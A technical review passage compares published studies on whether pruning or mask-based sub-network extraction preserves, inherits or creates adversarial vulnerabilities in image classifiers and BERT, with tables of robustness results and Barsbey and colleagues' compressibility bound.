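Several groups have tested whether attacks still work after ordinary pruning. In *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2018; conference version 2019), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues used a digit classifier with 431,000 weights and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.3 million. They removed individual weights until very few remained and fine-tuned each version. They then tried two iterated fast-gradient attacks and DeepFool in three ways: made on the pruned network and used against it, made on the full network and used against the pruned one, and made on the pruned network and used against the full one.

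With light pruning, attacks transferred well in both directions between the full and pruned networks. Near the point where further pruning would start to reduce ordinary accuracy, attacks from the full network became slightly less effective against the pruned one, a protection Zhao and colleagues describe as marginal. Adversarial examples from extremely sparse networks no longer worked on the full network, but those sparse networks had usually lost much of their accuracy, so few developers would use them.

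They deliberately chose attacks that transfer poorly. When they trained two networks from different random starts, only 7% of DeepFool's examples transferred between the digit classifiers and 60% between the CIFAR-10 classifiers. They suggest that attacks survive pruning because a pruned network largely preserves the original's features.

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tested larger networks without adversarial training. They removed between 10% and 50% of the filters in steps, fine-tuning after each one, and tried seven attacks. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for networks that lost the filters with the smallest weights, with ranges covering all five pruning levels.

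| Network | PGD: full | PGD: pruned | One-step: full | One-step: pruned | DeepFool: full | DeepFool: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.4% | 4.1–6.7% | 12.0% | 11.1–12.8% | 40.7% | 41.8–43.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.1% | 6.7–7.1% | 11.3% | 10.3–12.0% | 38.7% | 35.6–38.8% |
| ResNet50 | 7.8% | 7.1–8.3% | 15.4% | 11.9–13.6% | 37.1% | 33.8–40.4% |
| VGG19 | 7.7% | 7.3–8.3% | 17.8% | 16.9–18.1% | 38.9% | 37.1–39.0% |

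Vora and colleagues conclude that pruned networks are about as robust as the originals. They made all the adversarial examples on the full networks, and attacks transferred to a pruned network can understate its weakness. This limitation weakens any claim that a pruned network is safe, but not the view that vulnerabilities stay in the weights the task needs. Under PGD, the pruned networks already misclassified more than 90% of the images, so attacks made directly on them could have raised the error rate by less than 10 percentage points.

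A different way of choosing filters produced two exceptions. With 10% of their filters removed, MobileNet scored 18.3% under PGD and DenseNet121 scored 18.4%, more than twice the full networks' scores. With 20% removed, the scores fell back to 4.6% and 6.8%. If removing filters had removed the weakness, the benefit should have lasted when more were removed.

In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to many different pictures to cause errors. Because the same pattern works on many pictures, it exploits weaknesses that affect a network's answers generally. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, then compared two ways of pruning it.

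One method removed the 30% of neurons least active on ordinary pictures from one block of a trained network, then fine-tuned the rest. This had little effect on how well the attacks transferred. Matachana and colleagues infer that universal perturbations work through neurons that are often active on ordinary pictures. An accuracy-guided search is likely to keep many of these neurons.

The other method removed 10% of the filters from each layer during training. The resulting network resisted transferred attacks better on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10, perturbations crafted on it did only about half as much harm to the full network as the full network's own perturbations did. But it showed no clear advantage under fresh attacks, and its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for the full network. Pruning during training seems to have made the network learn different features,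 which have their own weaknesses. SeaM is closer to the first method in this respect, because it starts from a finished network.

The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that some experiments on pruning contradict each other.

### Inputs designed to survive pruning

Research on stolen networks provides another kind of evidence. A thief might prune a network before using it, so its owner needs a test that still identifies the pruned copy. One solution is a fingerprint, a set of inputs that the network answers in ways an unrelated network probably wouldn't.

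Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, make such inputs by using PGD to adjust random noise until the network confidently gives it a chosen label, such as "strawberry". To help the inputs survive pruning, they add small random changes to the network's weights at each step, so that the answer can't depend on the exact value of any one weight. They also filter out broad, smooth patterns, which many networks respond to in the same way.

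Wang and colleagues tested 100 inputs made for VGG16 on ImageNet. The table shows how many kept their label after the researchers removed some of the network's weights, and how many got the same label from VGG19, a separate network of similar design. Each survival figure is the sum of two scores that the researchers report separately.

| How they made the inputs | 40% of weights removed | 60% removed | 80% removed | VGG19 |
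|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 60 | 60 | 25 | 47 |
| With random changes to the weights | 90 | 83 | 60 | 60 |
| With random changes and the filter | 89 | 89 | 56 | 24 |

Removing most of the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left many of these strange responses intact. A response can survive pruning even if other networks don't share it. In the last row, with 60% of the weights removed, 89 inputs still worked on the pruned network, but only 24 worked on VGG19. A sub-network may therefore also keep weaknesses peculiar to the original network, like those that Crawford and colleagues call bugs.

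The inputs start from noise rather than real pictures, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues also designed them to keep working after pruning. With the basic method, only 25 of the 100 still worked after the network lost 80% of its weights. An attacker who expects a developer to prune a public network could use the same technique, but the results don't show how many ordinary adversarial examples would still work.

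### Pruning for a narrower task

People who think extraction removes vulnerabilities can reply that these experiments don't test their claim. Zhao et al., Vora et al., Matachana et al. and Wang et al. all pruned networks without narrowing their task. Few of the weights were therefore irrelevant to the task, whereas weights that detect foxes might be irrelevant to telling wolves from bears. If the vulnerabilities lie in weights for unwanted classes, ordinary pruning would leave most of those weights in place.

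The inheritance results for SeaM and ReMoS support this reply, although fine-tuning may explain part of them. Neither those experiments nor the four pruning studies tested attacks on a sub-network that kept its weights unchanged and classified inputs into only some of the original's classes.

The reply is also weaker for some attacks than for others. Removing the fox detector may stop an attack that makes the original classifier mistake a wolf for a fox, but "fox" isn't one of the sub-network's possible outputs anyway. Removing it wouldn't necessarily stop an attack that makes a wolf look like a bear. The sub-network still has to separate wolves from bears, and if it does so partly by a fragile texture, the mask search is likely to keep the weights that detect that texture. The two views therefore differ most clearly on attacks that push a picture from one target class to another.

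## The view that pruning creates new weaknesses

Under the first two views, a sub-network's weaknesses come from the original model. A third possibility is that pruning, or training a network to be easy to prune, adds new weaknesses. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) develop this argument furthest in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They think easily pruned networks depend on a few very strong neurons or directions, which an attacker can use to turn a tiny change in the image into a large change inside the network.

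### Strong directions

Barsbey and colleagues measure this effect with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network can magnify a change in its input. This is the sensitivity in Guo and colleagues' safety margin. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that two methods of training for robustness significantly lowered this constant in digit classifiers.

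A layer's weight matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions by its own factor, called a singular value. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. The square root of the sum of the squared singular values is the Frobenius norm, which measures the total size of the weights. Two layers can therefore have the same total size but differ greatly in the most they can stretch an input, as in this invented example.

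| | Even layer | Uneven layer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 1, 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 6 | 6 |
| Output length for a picture of length 1, spread evenly over the four directions | 3 | 3 |
| Largest output change from a perturbation of length 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| That change relative to the picture's output | 10% | 17% |

Both layers respond equally strongly to the picture, but an attacker who aligns the perturbation with a layer's strongest direction affects the uneven one more. The uneven layer is also easier to compress, because its two weakest directions contribute little.

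The same applies to neurons. A neuron's row sum, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, determines how far an attacker can shift its value by slightly changing every input. When a few neurons have much larger row sums than the rest, a developer can remove the others with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker can also focus on those few.

### The bound

Barsbey and colleagues call a layer compressible if a few of its parts account for nearly all of it. In structured compressibility, the parts are whole neurons or singular directions instead of single weights. For singular directions, the definition starts by sorting the singular values and keeping the k largest. The error ε is the share of the total that the others hold (it has nothing to do with the attack budget). The spread β is how far the k-th value falls below the largest, so a β of 0.5 means that it is half as large.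 Their theorem states that

spectral norm ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × √h/k × Frobenius norm

where h is the width of the layer.

The proof starts with the k largest values. Each is at least (1 − β) times the largest, so their sum is at least k(1 − β) times the largest. Their sum is also (1 − ε) times the total, so the largest value is at most (1 − ε)/(k(1 − β)) times the total. The total of the h values is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

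A lower k raises the bound because fewer directions share the layer's strength. A higher β raises it because that strength is unevenly divided even among those few directions. A lower ε raises it slightly, and larger weights raise it in proportion to their total size.

An upper bound can rise without the sensitivity rising, so Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower bound, √((1 − hε²)/k) times the Frobenius norm. The next table applies both bounds to a layer with h = 400, a Frobenius norm of 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.5. The middle column gives the actual spectral norm if the k largest values are evenly spaced and the others are all equal.

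| k | Lower bound | Spectral norm in the example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| 40 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 9.90 |

Reducing k from 100 to 40 multiplies the upper bound by 2.5 but the example's actual sensitivity by only 1.6. At k = 40 the upper bound is almost uninformative, because a spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm.

The bound for a whole network is the product of the layers' bounds, corrected for the alignment between consecutive layers, because a perturbation that one layer amplifies shrinks if it leaves that layer in a direction the next one barely responds to. With two classes and a standard loss, the attack can raise the average loss by at most its budget times the network's bound times the size of the output layer's weights.

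Barsbey and colleagues checked this on small networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss, but the two were closely correlated (0.947) across networks with different numbers of directions. The bound is therefore much more useful for ranking similar networks by vulnerability than for predicting how much damage an attack will do.

### Networks that are easy to prune

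In most of their experiments, Barsbey and colleagues made networks compressible by training them with various penalties that concentrate the weights, then attacked the networks without pruning them.

The first was a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. The researchers penalized the sum of its singular values and rescaled the weights at every step to keep their total size constant. With stronger penalties, they could remove more directions without reducing accuracy, but the network's accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the strongest directions.

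A pair of CIFAR-10 networks shows this alignment in more detail. Attacks on 100 images used all 20 leading directions in the ordinary network but only a few in the compressible one. In one example, PGD converged on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack with access only to the network's output scores also reached that direction, after about 200 steps.

The researchers then used a penalty that pushes whole neurons or filters towards zero. They tried it on fully connected networks, ResNet18, VGG16, a wide ResNet and several transformers, mostly attacking them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. ResNet18 showed the same pattern under AutoAttack. For networks without adversarial training, they generally used a quarter of the usual budget, because attacks at half the usual budget left one such transformer with only 0.2% accuracy. The table shows results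 for two pretrained transformers fine-tuned with the penalty, Swin on photographs of house numbers and ViT on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 92.0% | 38.3% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% | 92.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% | 89.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% | 87.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 82.9% | 11.1% |

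Swin lost only 1.4 points of clean accuracy but more than three quarters of its accuracy under attack, so a developer who tested it only on clean images would hardly notice the change. ViT also lost nine points of clean accuracy, so some of its decline under attack may reflect general damage. Weak penalties did little harm to either model and slightly increased the robustness of ResNet18 and the wide ResNet.

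Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but the penalty still reduced their robustness by about the same proportion as it did without adversarial training. This matters for extraction because a developer who wants a robust sub-network would start from an adversarially trained original.

Another experiment resembles extraction more closely. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with different penalties, froze its weights, and trained a new output layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was. SeaM also trains a head on top of unchanged weights, so its sub-networks could acquire the same weakness. But that weakness would come from the original's training, so the experiment supports the view that sub-networks inherit weaknesses as much as the view that pruning creates them.

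The theory also predicts that universal perturbations, single patterns that work on many pictures, can exploit a strong direction, because that direction is the same for every picture. Barsbey and colleagues found that simply enlarging the weights made networks more vulnerable to attacks designed for each picture, but not to universal ones. Making the weights more concentrated increased vulnerability to both. In the reverse test, training against universal perturbations greatly reduced the spread among the strongest filters.

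### Networks that somebody has pruned

Removing a layer's weakest neurons or directions leaves its strongest ones unchanged, so the layer's worst-case amplification stays the same. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a prunable network is vulnerable than why pruning would make it more vulnerable. Pruning can still weaken the layer's response to the picture while leaving the attacker's best direction intact, but the effect may be small. If the uneven layer loses its two weakest directions, its output for the picture shrinks from 3 to 2.92, and the attacker can still change that output by 0.5.

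Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect of compression itself most clearly with low-rank networks. Each large matrix in these networks is the product of two thin ones, so the networks have few directions from the start. Networks with fewer directions were less robust.

The researchers also removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one of which they had trained to be compressible. The compressible network never matched the unpruned ordinary one in clean or robust accuracy. After heavy pruning, however, it kept considerably more of each than the ordinary network did. A developer who must remove many filters could therefore get a more robust network by training for compressibility first. Fine-tuning after pruning introduced a further weakness, which a later section discusses.

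Earlier experiments had found that pruned networks can keep their clean accuracy while becoming easier to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) removed the smallest weights or filters in one go and then trained the remaining ones further. The table shows some of their results, with the one-step attack at the smallest of three budgets.

| Data and training | Weights removed | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
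|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | None | 99.0% | 70.3% | 0.3% |
| | 98%, singly | 99.0% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| | 75%, as filters | 98.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | None | 95.2% | 66.1% | 0.5% |
| | 94%, singly | 94.7% | 54.9% | 0.0% |
| | 60%, as filters | 94.5% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| Digits, trained against PGD | None | 99.0% | 97.3% | 92.5% |
| | 94%, singly | 98.8% | 95.6% | 90.6% |
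| | 65%, as filters | 98.9% | 89.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against PGD | None | 87.3% | 83.3% | 47.1% |
| | 70%, singly | 87.5% | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| | 50%, as filters | 87.3% | 83.7% | 47.8% |

In the ordinary networks, pruning lowered accuracy under the one-step attack by 11 to 23 points. But PGD had already defeated the unpruned versions, so they had almost no robustness to lose. Pruning made a crude attack more effective but would help a capable attacker very little.

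The networks trained against PGD are a better test. On digits, removing 94% of the weights individually lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.9 points, while removing 65% as whole filters lowered it by 17.1. This fits the idea that structured pruning is more dangerous, although Wang and colleagues suspect that pruned networks have too little capacity left. On CIFAR-10, moderate pruning of either kind caused no loss. All these networks continued adversarial training during pruning, whereas SeaM's do not.

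Guo and colleagues had found that moderate pruning made ordinary networks more robust, even under the one-step attack. The two groups' results may differ because they pruned differently. Guo and colleagues pruned gradually, retraining between rounds, and in their digit networks they removed the same share from every layer. Wang and colleagues pruned in one step, ranking the weights of the entire network together, which can leave some layers much sparser than others.

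*One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning* (Zhong, You and colleagues, 2023) compared more than ten structured pruning methods. Each method started from the same trained network, removed about 44% of it, and was allowed about 300 rounds of further training. The table gives results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, using the version of each pruned network that had the best clean accuracy.

| Pruning method | Clean | PGD |
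|---|---|---|
| None | 93.24% | 42.58% |
| HRank | 92.27% | 32.51% |
| LRF | 93.93% | 34.86% |
| NPPM | 93.55% | 37.12% |
| CC | 94.04% | 37.85% |
| FPGM | 93.60% | 43.55% |
| SFP | 93.15% | 44.10% |
| SR-GKP (their own) | 94.08% | 43.85% |

LRF improved clean accuracy but lost nearly eight points of accuracy under attack, while two older methods, FPGM and SFP, lost none. Methods with similar clean accuracy can evidently differ widely in robustness. On the smaller ResNet-32, almost every method lowered accuracy under PGD, from 35.4% to between 26% and 32% in most cases. This may be because the smaller network had less spare capacity.

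However, the attack was weak. It took three steps of 2/255 from the original picture, so it could change a pixel by at most 6/255, although 8/255 was allowed. Vora and colleagues' ordinary networks scored 7% to 8% under PGD, compared with 42.58% here. A stronger attack might erase most of the differences between these methods, because none of the networks in the table had adversarial training.

Zhong and colleagues think pruned networks rely more on the finest detail in a picture, which an attacker can easily disturb. When they rebuilt the test pictures from fine detail alone, the unpruned network classified 50.8% correctly at one cut-off, and three pruned ones classified 55.5% to 57.5%. This links the third view to the second, because fine detail is a likely source of fragile features. With fewer weights, a network may depend more on shortcuts that need few of them to predict the class.

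Their own method therefore favours smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights have similar values, because such kernels respond less to fine detail. It groups a layer's filters by average smoothness and removes the same slices from every filter in a group, so the remaining weights still form a regular table. The pruned network did slightly better under attack than the unpruned one, but so did a network pruned with SFP, which does not use smoothness. Barsbey and colleagues found that the largest row sums were smaller after smoothness pruning than after standard filter pruning, although the smoothness method does not limit them directly.

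Structured pruning doesn't always weaken a network, even under the same attack. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed filters from CIFAR-10 networks and fine-tuned them on clean images. Accuracy under a one-step attack rose by 3.68 points for ResNet56 and 0.64 for MobileNetV2 but fell by 2.21 for VGG16. They attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, which would help deeper networks most. Without testing a stronger attack, we can't tell whether the improved networks were really harder to fool.

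### Masks over single weights

SeaM removes individual weights anywhere in the network, so the theory of structured compressibility doesn't apply to it directly. A mask could still leave most of a layer's weights in a few neurons, and Barsbey and colleagues treat such a concentration the same way whatever its cause. But a mask also reduces the total size of the weights, which lowers the bound.

Suppose a mask reduces k from 100 to 40 in the worked example and leaves ε and β unchanged. If it keeps 10% of the weights, all of typical size, the Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 3.2 and the upper bound falls from 3.96 to 3.13. If it keeps the same share but selects larger weights that hold half the sum of squares, the Frobenius norm is 7.1 and the bound rises to 7.0. Two masks with the same retention rate could therefore have opposite effects. The bound is also compatible with the theorem that pruning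 cannot hurt, because the theorem allows the total size to fall, whereas Barsbey and colleagues' argument compares layers of equal size.

Scattered zeros may even help against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, because the neuron version of Barsbey and colleagues' bound falls when each neuron depends on fewer weights. They tested this by penalizing individual weights in networks that they were also making compressible by neuron, and the extra penalty offset the harm from that compressibility. It did not do so in networks with a few dominant singular directions, which they tested with attacks that limit the total change to the image.

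Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, offer an argument that does cover single weights. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it limits how much a relative change in the input can grow:

relative change in output ≤ condition number × relative change in input

Heavy pruning can empty rows or columns of a weight matrix, which may reduce its smallest singular value to zero and make its condition number infinite. Feng and colleagues accept that moderate sparsity helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, but argue that the condition number matters most when very few weights remain. They report that penalizing high condition numbers during training makes heavily pruned networks significantly more robust.

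An infinite condition number is less alarming than it sounds. Removing the uneven layer's weakest direction raises its condition number from 5 to infinity, yet the layer still amplifies perturbations by no more than a factor of 5. The number is infinite because a picture's entire signal could lie in the removed direction, and any perturbation would then outweigh what is left. A mask search that keeps accuracy high on the target classes should rarely remove the whole signal from their pictures. The danger is greater for pictures that keep only a weak signal, which the network may still classify correctly until someone attacks them.

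These arguments about masks don't rule out a weakness introduced by SeaM's head. Removing 90% of the weights may make the signals that reach the head much smaller, and the search can restore the sub-network's confidence by giving the head larger weights. Those weights would amplify an attacker's changes along with the signal. In Barsbey and colleagues' bound for two classes, the size of the output layer multiplies everything before it, so a large enough head could cancel any reduction from the mask. They acknowledge that practical compression can have several effects at once, where smaller weights help and greater imbalance hurts, and they leave the combined effect to future work.

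## The view that robustness survives if the search asks for it

According to the fourth view, a sub-network becomes less robust because the loss that guides its mask is computed only on ordinary pictures. If the loss also included attacked pictures, the search should keep the weights that help under attack and drop those an attacker can exploit. People who hold this view can accept that accuracy-guided masks keep fragile features, because they expect a search that includes attacked pictures to choose different weights.

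### Adding the attacker to the objective

In their survey, Piras and colleagues write ordinary and adversarial pruning as two versions of one problem.

Clean search: minimise, over masks m that keep at most k weights, the average of L(w ⊙ m, x, y)

Robust search: minimise, over the same masks, the average of [ the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of L(w ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ]

Here w stands for the trained weights, ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, x is a picture and y its correct class. The two versions differ only in the picture, because the robust search replaces x with the most harmful version of x that the budget allows. With a budget of zero, the two objectives are identical. The most harmful change depends on the mask, so the search has to attack each new candidate mask afresh. Adversarial training solves the same nested problem by adjusting the weights, whereas this search keeps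 them fixed and changes the mask. SeaM uses the clean objective with a penalty on retention instead of the limit k.

The invented wolf-and-bear network from the section on fragile features shows how much this can matter. It used an animal's outline, which an attacker could hardly disturb, and a faint texture that the attacker could reverse.

| Features kept | Loss on an ordinary picture | Loss on an attacked picture |
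|---|---|---|
| Outline and texture | 0.05 | 2.31 |
| Outline only | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A search that scores sub-networks on robustness would remove texture features even if keeping them took no extra weights, whereas one that scores on clean accuracy would remove them only if they used a large share of the weights.

### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, put the robust objective into practice in five steps:

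1. They train the full network adversarially.
2. They give every weight a score proportional to its value, scaled separately for each layer.
3. They train the scores for 20 epochs while the weights stay fixed. At each update, the network uses only the k weights with the largest scores, ignoring signs. The algorithm attacks this masked network with PGD, calculates the loss on the attacked pictures, and adjusts all the scores, including those of weights currently switched off.
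4. They fix the mask by keeping the top k weights.
5. They fine-tune the kept weights with adversarial training.

The comparison method, magnitude pruning, also starts from an adversarially trained network and ends with adversarial fine-tuning, but it removes the smallest weights. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with 50 steps, 10 restarts and the usual budget of 8/255. The full network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under attack.

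| Weights removed | Magnitude: clean | Magnitude: attacked | HYDRA: clean | HYDRA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8% | 47.7% | 80.5% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 78.9% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 63.2% | 34.1% | 73.2% | 41.7% |

With 90% of weights removed, which is typical of SeaM, the robust search improved accuracy under attack by only 1.8 points. The gain grew to 7.6 points at 99% removal, where few weights remain. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the gain was 1.8 points at 95% removal and 3.2 at 99%, but accuracy under attack at 99% was still only 13.0%, compared with 32.0% for the full network.

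Searching with a robust loss doesn't guarantee a good mask. When Sehwag and colleagues started the same search from random scores, the VGG16 networks had about 45% accuracy under attack with 90% of their weights removed, which was worse than magnitude pruning. Starting from the weights' own values produced much larger gradients, and the search converged faster and to a better mask. The final masks still differed from those of magnitude pruning, because they dropped some large weights and kept some smaller ones.

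### Changing only the search

HYDRA's fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much robustness the mask itself preserves. Sehwag and colleagues also ran searches without fine-tuning, removing half the weights of VGG16 and leaving the rest unchanged. They tried each search on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one.

| Original network | Original: clean | Original: attacked | Clean accuracy after a clean search | Robust accuracy after a robust search |
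|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0% | 95.0% | 43.5% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 51.9% | 94.1% | 51.4% |

The ordinary network had no robustness, but masking out some of its weights, without changing the rest, produced a sub-network that classified 43.5% of attacked pictures correctly. Choosing which weights to keep can evidently create robustness as well as preserve it.

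The clean search on the adversarially trained network is closer to what SeaM would do with a robust original. It raised clean accuracy from 82.7% to 94.1%, almost the level of an ordinary network. Sehwag and colleagues don't report how this sub-network performed under attack. But adversarial training had lowered the full network's clean accuracy by about 12 points, and a mask that recovers nearly all of them probably removes much of the robustness too. If so, a developer who ran an accuracy-guided search on a robust model would get a more accurate sub-network and might not notice that it was less robust.

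Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) compared the two losses directly on text classification in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*. They learned masks for BERT, a widely used language model, with and without the adversarial part of the search loss, then trained the kept weights on the task with BERT's default settings. The next table gives accuracy on clean texts and under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms until the model's answer changes.

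| Task | Weights kept | Clean: robust search | Clean: clean search | Attacked: full BERT | Attacked: robust search | Attacked: clean search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 12.2% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| News topics | 60% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 14.9% | 28.5% | 8.8% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 70% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 3.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly differed between the two searches, so it did not reveal the difference under attack. The clean search left the model less robust than full BERT. These results are good evidence for the fourth view, but Zheng and colleagues chose the retention rate that gave the best robustness, which favors the robust search, and the robust search's advantage disappeared when they removed most of the weights.

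### Robust masks in untrained networks

If a mask can create robustness, the network may not need training at all. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) applied the robust objective to networks with untrained random weights. A sub-network that kept 20% of ResNet18's weights was only 2.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD than a full ResNet18 with adversarial training. The search worked when it removed single weights but failed when it removed whole channels. Attacks made on one sub-network also transferred poorly to others of different sizes cut from the same random network, so the mask determined many of a sub-network's weaknesses too.

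Fu and colleagues then ran the same robust search on trained networks. Masks in adversarially trained networks had the best robust accuracy and masks in ordinarily trained networks the worst, with random networks in between. It seems harder to build a robust classifier from ordinarily trained weights than from random ones. They also learned a CIFAR-100 mask in a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the weights kept, this mask scored 1.7 points lower under attack than one in a random network. A robust original may therefore help little if its adversarial training used different classes.

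Later tests of the random-network method found lower robust accuracy. Piras and colleagues obtained only 14% to 17% with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and report that they couldn't reproduce the published results. Another set of runs, in the S2AP study described below, reached 33% to 35%. Those searches lasted only 20 epochs, which may explain some of the shortfall.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-Initialized Networks*, got much better results with random weights that were all either +1 or −1. After they removed 99% of ResNet34's weights, the sub-network reached 45.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They reported 42.7% for HYDRA, 35.0% for Fu and colleagues' method and 43.3% for an adversarially trained full network. Much of the improvement came from keeping a larger share of the weights in small layers. When they removed the same share from every layer, robust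 accuracy fell to about 35%.

### Sharp minima and S2AP

Choosing the top k weights makes a search unstable. Suppose four weights have scores of 0.50, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.10, and the mask keeps two. If an update lowers the second score to 0.29, the third weight replaces the second, and the loss may jump although the scores have barely changed. A large network can have many scores close to the cut-off. The search may then settle in a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but slightly different scores would make it much higher.

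Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, look for scores that still work after a small disturbance:

minimise over scores s: the maximum, over small changes z, of the robust loss with scores s + z

At each update, the algorithm first attacks the images as HYDRA does. It then adds a small disturbance, z, to the scores in the direction that raises the loss most and calculates the gradient there. It uses that gradient to update the scores, then subtracts z. The size of z is limited to a small fraction of the size of each layer's scores, between 0.1% and 0.75% in the experiments on image networks. The first five of the 20 search epochs run without z.

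S2AP works with any search that learns scores. The researchers added it to HYDRA and to HARP, a related method that also learns how many weights each layer should keep. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 points, but several gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Results on photographs of house numbers were erratic. For the same wide ResNet, S2AP raised HYDRA's robust accuracy by 11.2 points at 99% removal but lowered it by 5.1 points at 95%. The researchers also chose the size of the disturbance by the robust accuracy it gave, which could exaggerate the benefit if they measured that accuracy on the test pictures.

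These comparisons include fine-tuning, which S2AP also changes. The results for the masks alone, with the kept weights unchanged, are more useful for extraction. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Weights removed | ResNet18, HYDRA | ResNet18, HYDRA with S2AP | VGG16, HYDRA | VGG16, HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 49.4% | 45.1% | 45.1% |
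| 80% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 40.3% | 41.4% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 45.6% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| 99% | 35.2% | 36.7% | 20.5% | 29.7% |

ResNet18 kept nearly all of its robustness with a tenth of its weights, all unchanged. VGG16 lost seven points with HYDRA's mask and 4.5 with S2AP. A developer can therefore preserve most of a classifier's robustness at SeaM's usual retention rate without retraining the weights, at least when the classes stay the same.

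Piras and colleagues also measured mask stability by the share of entries that differ between the first mask and each later one. With S2AP, the masks generally stayed closer to the first, but this isn't necessarily an advantage, because a search that never changed its mask would be perfectly stable. The better evidence for disturbing the scores is that disturbing the weights during the search worked less well. At 90% removal, disturbing the weights gave a ResNet18 mask that scored 45.2%, below the 47.4% of plain HYDRA.

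### New attacks on published methods

Most of the published figures for adversarial pruning came from attacks weaker than AutoAttack. The survey by Piras and colleagues covers 26 methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack. The researchers obtained code for 11, pruned 168 networks and attacked them with AutoAttack. Where they could compare their results with published PGD figures, the published robustness was typically three to six points too high. RobustBird, which finds a mask early in training, had a published figure of 49.1% for ResNet18 at 90% removal, but the new test gave 43.4%.

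Much of the robustness survived the stronger attack, as the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 show. The last two methods use a robust search.

| Method | Full network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Not reported | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Magnitude pruning, share set for each layer | Not reported | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
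| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |

A simple formula that sets each layer's share of weights closed most of the gap between magnitude pruning and HYDRA when 90% and 99% of the weights were removed. HARP, which learns these shares, lost only about four points even at 99%. How a method distributes the remaining weights across layers can therefore matter as much as whether its search includes attacks. HARP was the most robust method under small perturbations, while HYDRA was the most robust under large ones.

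### Masks that ignore attacks

The magnitude-pruning results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the fourth view, in which robustness survives only if the search selects for it. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights without using attacks to choose them, yet the networks kept much of their robustness. A likely reason is that adversarial fine-tuning makes up for a mediocre mask.

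Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, also found that robustness survived pruning in a small digit classifier. They trained it adversarially, removed the smallest 20% to 80% of its weights and retrained it. Accuracy under PGD attack stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%, compared with 91.2% without pruning.

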